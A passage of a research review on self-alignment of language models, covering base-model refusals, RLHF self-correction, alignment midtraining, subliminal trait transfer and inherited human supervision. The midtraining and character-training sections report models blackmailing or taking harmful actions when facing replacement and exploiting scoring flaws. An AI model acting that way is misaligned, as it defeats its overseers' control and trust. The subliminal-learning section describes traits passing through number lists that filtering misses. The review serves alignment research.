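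But people writing about their own lives on the web don't open replies with "As an AI". Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both postdate ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain chatbot refusals that they have learned to reproduce. Comments under the post say that Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, and that Gemma 2's developers filtered out unsafe text. When such a model refuses, it may be copying an aligned assistant, much as the Olmo 3 base model learned to open its reasoning with "Okay".

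LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests. The average refusal rate for harmless requests was so low that LLaMA 1 can't have refused more than about a tenth of them, so it must have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. Kissane and colleagues suggest that chat tuning may have changed this model's refusal mechanism more deeply, though they note that LLaMA 1 was also generally less capable.

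Pythia 12B, another model with older training data, refused only 13 percent of harmful requests. With a prompt that described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, but often by replying that it did not understand. Without a figure for harmless requests under that prompt, these refusals could simply reflect a failure to interpret the requests. One commenter plausibly suggests that older models refuse at all because human assistants often decline harmful instructions, and a model trained on text about them will predict the same of a character called "Assistant". Another adds that it would probably predict fewer scruples in a "henchman". If so, what the model has learned about a norm includes who tends to follow it, and the name in the prompt affects whether the norm shows up in its answer.

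### Self-correction after a little RLHF

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of tuning more systematically in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They studied Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters after 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF for helpful dialogue. The models are old, but few later experiments have varied both size and tuning in this way.

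In one test, for example, models must say whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone to book a cab. Nothing in the question indicates which, so the right answer is that one can't tell. Models with up to 22 billion parameters showed little bias on the plain question, but larger ones increasingly chose the stereotype. On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 means always following the stereotype, the largest model scored about 0.20 after 800 training steps. Adding an instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced this by about 43 percent. When the model first reasoned about how to avoid bias, the score fell by about 84 percent.

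Ganguli and colleagues never defined bias in their prompts, so the models had to have the concept already. They attribute self-correction to two abilities that appear at around 22 billion parameters: following instructions and understanding concepts of harm learned from the training data. Additional RLHF training reduced bias most when the prompt asked for an unbiased answer, which fits the idea that RLHF mainly improved instruction following.

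In another test, the model chose pronouns for people in various occupations. After only 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model could avoid gender stereotypes almost completely, or match US employment statistics almost exactly, depending on the instruction. Further RLHF made no clear difference. Fifty steps can hardly have taught the model the share of women in 60 occupations, so at least that knowledge came from pretraining.

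The third test concerned admission to a law school class, with instructions to ignore race. After 50 steps, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. The difference disappeared at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to admit the Black student. RLHF seems to have pushed the model's answers in one direction, past equal treatment. If it had been teaching the model what the instruction meant, the answers would probably have settled near equal treatment.

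Other results suggest that tuning does teach some norms. Without any instruction, the models showed less bias about gender, race and sexual orientation than about age or disability. Ganguli and colleagues speculate that crowdworkers had tested the models more often on the first three subjects while collecting the RLHF data. Every model in the experiment had been through some RLHF, so the results don't show what a raw model would do with the same instructions.

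### Teaching norms before the assistant

Several groups have recently tried to teach norms separately from assistant tuning by first training models on documents about those norms. This is usually called midtraining on principles, or alignment midtraining. A model trained on thousands of articles about its constitution should learn more from a few demonstrations of following it.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of raw Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents about a model's intended values. One set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other attributed them to a love of American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favored cheaper options in art and transport, while the second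 took more pro-American political positions. The raw model surely knew about thrift and patriotism already, so the documents mainly supplied the link between a value and the fine-tuning examples.

In a more serious test, similar to SIGMA's, an email agent faces replacement. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 68 percent of the time. Training it on 41 million tokens of documents and then on demonstrations reduced the rate to 5 percent. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54 to 7 percent. A version of deliberative alignment, which used demonstrations that included reasoning but no documents, reduced the rates to 48 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and 14 percent for Qwen3-32B. Documents alone and demonstrations alone both did much worse than the combination. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so for that model the documents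 greatly reduced the data needed but had no effect that enough demonstrations couldn't match.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) cites a related experiment on a larger base model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a 394-million-token corpus based on Anthropic's constitution. Models trained on this corpus blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control model, both before and after SFT, and the difference survived further training on school mathematics. But their advantage in resisting pressure and settling conflicts between values disappeared after SFT. Assistant tuning can weaken norms as well as teach them, since SFT made every model, including the control, more likely to blackmail.

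OpenAI had less success with stories about AI. Its researchers built on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by Tice and colleagues, which disputes the assumption that pretraining leaves a model neutral and reports that text about misbehaving AI makes models behave worse. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the OpenAI researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, and another copy on as many about badly behaved AI. Both copies then went through reasoning training with no safety data. On questions close to the documents, the copies differed slightly, in the expected direction. On conversations they scored about the same, and on several tests both beat a model trained on neither set. On agent tasks, neither set made a significant difference on average.

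OpenAI suggests that both sets made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, whichever side the stories took. That would make sense if the model had already learned which behavior people approve of and the documents mostly cued that knowledge.

### Norms from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put the norms into the pretraining data. An existing model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, added a short first-person comment to about 10 percent of the documents. Each comment relates its document to a constitution and cites the constitution's articles. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55 percent of the training text. The researchers pretrained models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on this text, then trained them as assistants on answers in the same voice.

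To test whether timing matters, the researchers gave some models the comments throughout pretraining and others only at the end. In moral dilemmas about AI, the 3-billion-parameter model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments, and 18 points less often than one with no comments. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest among the early model's values, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the others. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks. The researchers inferred choices in the dilemmas from the probabilities of the answer options, because such small models often give noncommittal answers when they write freely.

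One experiment comes close to showing that an assistant can acquire a norm from pretraining alone. Minder and colleagues removed every tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, and repeated this for five articles. The finished model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21 percent of the normal rate on average, while a model with ordinary pretraining never cited it.

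Tuning still determined much of the model's behavior. When the researchers replaced the matching assistant answers with ordinary ones, most of the improvement in the dilemmas disappeared. The early model had learned the values as those of a particular speaker, and the assistant expressed them only if tuning made it sound like that speaker. No one had yet tuned the 3-billion-parameter model as an assistant, but an assistant had already written 2.7 billion tokens of its training text, so the model was raw only in a limited sense.

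### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Real norms appear many times in a model's training data, which makes it hard to separate knowledge of a norm from behavior. Baines and colleagues therefore invented a fictional world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships under the Qalvori Charter. The charter gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work and does not mention cost. They trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on general instructions, and finally on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice later conflicted with the cheapest one, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

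They then replaced 2 percent of the examples (164) with cases in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The rate fell to 13 percent. In conversation, however, the model could still recite the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as before. Some models trained by reinforcement learning quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning and still chose the cheaper crew.

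When the researchers instead trained a model to put profit first and added 2 percent of examples that favored the charter, its rate of profitable choices fell from 92 to 46 percent, a much smaller drop. Profit is a familiar motive from pretraining, which may have made it harder to override. Putting profit first is also a simpler rule to apply.

The charter's rules also transferred poorly to situations without examples. After fine-tuning on five clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 percent of the time if it had also been trained on documents about them, and 19 percent if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, those documents raised the rate only from 26 to 37 percent. Replacing the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions made the benefit even smaller.

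In Sun and colleagues' SELF-ALIGN, by contrast, the raw model learned to decline harmful requests although none of its exemplars contained one. The models and tests are too different for a close comparison, but a likely reason is that pretraining text contains many examples of people refusing to help with a crime and none of anyone applying the Qalvori Charter. Knowledge of such common norms probably comes from pretraining. LLaMA 1 could tell harmful requests from harmless ones even though it was trained before there were many chatbots to copy. The raw models in Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei's tests mostly matched people's judgments about everyday morality, though those newer models may have learned some of this from assistant text. A seed or a set of documents may have to supply knowledge of rules that are new, local or specific to one company.

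Whether a model follows a norm depends more on what comes after pretraining, and a small amount of contrary data can stop it from following a norm it still knows. A developer who starts from a raw model can probably state a familiar norm in one line, but needs to demonstrate an unfamiliar one. The developer also needs to check that no other training examples reward breaking the norm.

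## Does inherited supervision weaken the claim of self-alignment?

Sceptics say that a pipeline that trains an instruction-tuned model on its own judgments still depends on human labelling. The company that made the checkpoint paid people to label answers, even if the developer who downloads it never does. The objection also applies to pipelines that start from raw weights but use a tuned model to write or judge their data. In the SALMON paper, Sun and colleagues raise it against most earlier work on AI feedback, whose methods, they say, "inherit the heavy dependency on the human-annotated preferences" behind their starting models.

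The usual reply is that the aim was to need fewer new human labels. Bai and colleagues said they wanted to make human supervision in Constitutional AI "as efficacious as possible", not to remove it. Upstream labels fit that aim because later projects can reuse them. Suppose a developer rewrites their principles nine times, and each of the ten versions needs its own 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. If people made every comparison, the project would need about 1.96 million human comparisons, including 135,296 for helpfulness that all ten versions share. With AI labels for harmlessness, it would need only the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people, about 7 percent of that total.

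That answers the sceptic on cost, but Bai and colleagues also wanted people to be able to read a model's training goals, because no one can "summarize the collective impact" of tens of thousands of labels. Starting from a helpful checkpoint brings such labels back, since the model learned what a helpful answer is from comparisons that people can't study as they can the 16 principles. The paper's abstract calls the list of principles "the only human oversight", which is true of harmlessness but not of the whole assistant.

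Sun and colleagues hope that self-alignment will eventually work on tasks too hard for people to evaluate. The sceptic's point is strong here, because if a pipeline's judge got its skill from human labels, even inexpensive ones, the pipeline's success is poor evidence that self-alignment will work on tasks people can't label.

### What one tuned model passes on

SALMON's table of human supervision lists 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference annotations for LLaMA-2-Chat, a total of 1,445,631 labels. Four developers could each use LLaMA-2-Chat in a different way to build a new assistant. The first continues training its weights. The second trains a raw model on 10,000 of its responses, each about 250 tokens long. The third uses it to pick the better response in each of 10,000 pairs written by a raw model. The fourth uses it only to write 10,000 prompts.

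The first developer inherits all the changes that Meta's labels made to the model. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so the preference labels contain at most about 177 kilobytes of information. The demonstrations add the text of 27,540 answers.

The second developer's data has 2.5 million tokens, but a raw model would have produced many of them anyway. For the 7B version, Lin and colleagues found that the raw model's most likely token matches LLaMA-2-Chat's 77.7 percent of the time. At that rate, the two models would differ at about 560,000 positions in the borrowed responses.

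The third developer gets at most 10,000 bits, less than 1 percent of the maximum for Meta's preferences. The fourth gets varied requests to practise on but little information about how to answer them. Yuan and colleagues used Llama 2-Chat in this last way for their Self-Rewarding model.

| Taken from LLaMA-2-Chat | What reaches the new model | Rough size | Labels if all count | Labels if only new ones count |
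|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything the tuning changed | Up to 1,418,091 bits, plus 27,540 written answers | 1,445,631 | 0 |
| 10,000 responses | Wording, opinions and refusals to imitate | About 560,000 tokens that differ from the raw model's first choice | 1,445,631 | 0 |
| 10,000 judgments | Which of two responses to prefer | Up to 10,000 bits | 1,445,631 | 0 |
| 10,000 prompts | Which requests to practise on | Almost nothing about good answers | 1,445,631 | 0 |

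Neither way of counting distinguishes between the four developers. Attributing the full total to each of them treats a list of prompts as if it contained over a million judgments. It also counts the same labels again for every project, so if a thousand teams downloaded LLaMA-2-Chat, they would together be assigned 1.4 billion labels, although people made only 1.4 million. Many of the labels may also have been unnecessary for a given result. SALMON's model, Dromedary-2, matched LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench after its supervised stage without using any of them.

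Counting borrowed supervision as zero is wrong because the developers would have to replace it. Without LLaMA-2-Chat, the third developer would need another judge, and might have to pay people for 10,000 comparisons. A fairer measure is therefore how much new human work it would take to reach the same result without the borrowed part. Replacing the prompts may take almost none, since Self-Instruct showed that a raw model can write its own. The work needed to replace the weights depends on the goal. A few thousand examples can produce a passable chat assistant, but training a model to follow precise instructions seems to take much more.

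Sun and colleagues mix the two ways of counting in their table. They leave out every model trained on another model's answers, so they treat those answers as a significant form of inherited supervision. But they list Dromedary-2 as using zero preference annotations, even though its reward model relies on existing human preferences.

### Opinions and hidden traits

Replacement cost covers only what a developer wanted from a tuned model, but the model may also pass on things the developer didn't want, such as its opinions.

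*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned raw Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and classified their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. One of the training datasets, WildChat, consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Training on WildChat raised the probability that the 3-billion-parameter Llama model would answer neutrally about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of this shift happened in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of an answer supporting immigration by 15. A developer's choice between these datasets for teaching instruction following therefore also affects how the assistant talks about immigration.

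Later preference training usually changed these stances much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express the same values. There were exceptions, such as a 27-point rise in support on climate change with one algorithm. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference training could substantially change the model's stances. A constitution that doesn't mention immigration will probably leave the inherited stance on it largely unchanged.

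A careful reader could notice GPT-3.5's neutrality in the training data. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it. For example, a teacher model whose prompt says it loves owls continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a properly formatted list, then fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers alone. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the teacher's favorite more than a control student trained on numbers from a model without the prompt.

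Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with new traits. In one case, a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on 10,000 number lists named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, against 0.06 percent for the control. Inspecting the data would hardly have helped to detect such traits, since a classifier trained to tell the numbers of a teacher that favored pandas from the control's scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The effect varied by trait and model. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

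Transfer depends heavily on whether the teacher and student share a starting model. Cloud and colleagues argue that when a student has the same initial weights as its teacher, learning to imitate the teacher on any data tends to move it towards the teacher in other respects too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows a similar limit for a skill. A Qwen model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and learning from those answers raised the original model's counting accuracy by 16.8 points, or by 32.5 points in a second version that trained only part of the network. A student from another family, Nemotron, gained nothing.

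In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the parts of a shared start, such as initial weights and data order. They used small raw models from the Pythia family, some of which have the same initial weights but saw their pretraining data in a different order. The table shows how many students came to favor the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much that animal's probability typically rose among those students.

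| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur when the teacher and student start from different models, but it is far stronger when they start from the same one. The students were raw models, so starting from raw weights does not prevent transfer if a tuned version of the same model generates the data.

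Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to training small adapters instead of the whole network, since it disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights, so adapters can't be the whole explanation. Even so, a trait isn't inherited reliably if it fades when the prompt changes, as it did in the experiments by Nief, Fu and colleagues. One student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with an empty one.

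Self-alignment often meets the shared-start condition. Hugging Face's version of Constitutional AI, for instance, trained raw Mistral-7B on answers by Mistral-7B-Instruct. The subliminal experiments planted one strong preference and trained the student on little else, so an ordinary assistant may pass on its habits much less strongly. Still, the experiments show that filtering a tuned model's responses for unwanted content may not remove all of its influence. Testing the student for the teacher's known quirks may not be enough either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait sometimes strengthens a related trait in the student more than the original one.

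### Teaching a tuned model new principles

If inherited traits were hard to change, a pipeline that starts from a tuned model could do little more than refine an assistant someone else had trained. Character training, which gives an assistant a chosen personality or set of values, is a good test of this because it usually starts from a tuned model.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trains 11 personas into instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each persona has a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers prompts. DPO then trains each smaller model, the student, to prefer these answers to its own. The next stage is closer to self-alignment. The student writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is then trained on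 them with SFT.

The new personas largely replaced the old one. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits they might adopt had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on a constitution about love for all living beings. Some of the agreement after training may come from GLM 4.5 Air, which taught all three models and also judged which traits they showed.

DPO did not fully remove the original assistant's behavior. Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a first question, then asked the trained one to continue. They used a classifier to identify the intended persona from the continuation, with 1 as a perfect score. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO, when the models more often reverted to the generic helpful assistant, and from 0.86 to 0.95 after the models had also been trained on their own reflections. Some inherited behavior remained after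 both stages. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refused, and so did its sarcastic, poetic and casual versions, each in its own style.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) started with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already tuned. They trained it on documents about a constitution, then on its own answers with the constitution removed from the prompt, and finally by reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The constitution included preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies, which the model rarely chose before training and almost always chose afterwards.

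The results were mixed for rules that gpt-oss-20b already partly followed. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers to requests disguised as math problems. They exploited flaws in the scoring less often in one set of tasks, but about as often as before in a test of coding agents. Two of the three versions also took harmful actions somewhat more often in a simulated workplace. Prior tuning evidently didn't stop the model from learning new preferences, but it is harder to tell what the constitution added where OpenAI had already taught something similar.

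Checkpoints also differ in how readily they adopt a constitution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tried to teach several models to avoid risky bets. With the best constitution, Gemma-4-31B went from almost never making the cautious choice to making it nearly as often as a model with the constitution in its prompt. On bets with medium stakes, no constitution changed Qwen3.5-9B's choices much. The two models differ in both size and earlier tuning, so either could be the reason.

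None of these experiments trains the raw version of the same model for comparison. Lowet and Kurzeja came closest, reporting that constitutional adapters trained directly on instruct checkpoints "did not consistently outperform" adapters trained on the base model and then attached to the instruct version. Starting from the tuned model gave no clear advantage for learning the principles. But both finished assistants had been through ordinary tuning, so the result doesn't show how a constitution would work without it.

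*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses a starting point between a raw model and an instruct checkpoint. The researchers wanted models that could follow instructions but hadn't yet learned values from the instruction data. They took Tülu 3, a large public SFT dataset, and had another model remove every example relevant to a list of values from Anthropic's constitution. Then they fine-tuned four raw models on the remaining 19,748 examples. DPO on 4,000 pairs for a single value consistently moved these models towards that value. The researchers were studying how one value affects others, not whether a tuned start helps, but their method separates learning to follow instructions from learning values, which an instruct checkpoint combines. Their models still inherit some supervision, since other assistants wrote many of the Tülu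 3 answers, and a filter for visible values can't catch a subliminal trait.

### What a "from scratch" claim should disclose

To let readers check such a claim, a paper should say which meaning of "from scratch" it uses. It should name the exact starting checkpoint and any instruction data known to be in that checkpoint's pretraining. It should also list every other model that wrote, judged or filtered data or helped choose the final checkpoint, with the number of items each one handled. It should count the human work done for the project separately from the human work it reused.

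Dromedary-2 is a useful example because Sun and colleagues name their datasets, so outsiders can reconstruct most of the list.

| What to disclose | Dromedary-2 |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Raw LLaMA-2-70b |
| New human writing | 6 exemplars and 31 principles, plus 3 principles against reward hacking |
| Other new human work | Reading outputs to find reward hacking, deciding which principles to use more often for which prompts, setting bonuses for length and language |
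| Reused human work | 320,000 preferences, and prompts from public datasets |
| Work by other models | Anthropic's models wrote the responses compared in half of those preferences |

The decisions in the third row are easy to overlook because they produce no dataset. But a few of them, such as applying the ethical principle more often to red-team prompts, can affect thousands of training examples.

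The last row is relevant to their definition of "from scratch", which rules out relying on existing well-aligned models. Bai and colleagues describe Anthropic's preference data as humans choosing between pairs of model-generated responses, so even these human labels depend partly on an earlier assistant. Dromedary-2 never learned to imitate those responses, and they probably had little influence, but readers can judge this only if the paper says where the responses came from.

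With this list, Sun and colleagues could have made the narrower claim that they built Dromedary-2 from raw weights using a reward model trained on existing human preferences, without new preference labels or training on another assistant's answers.
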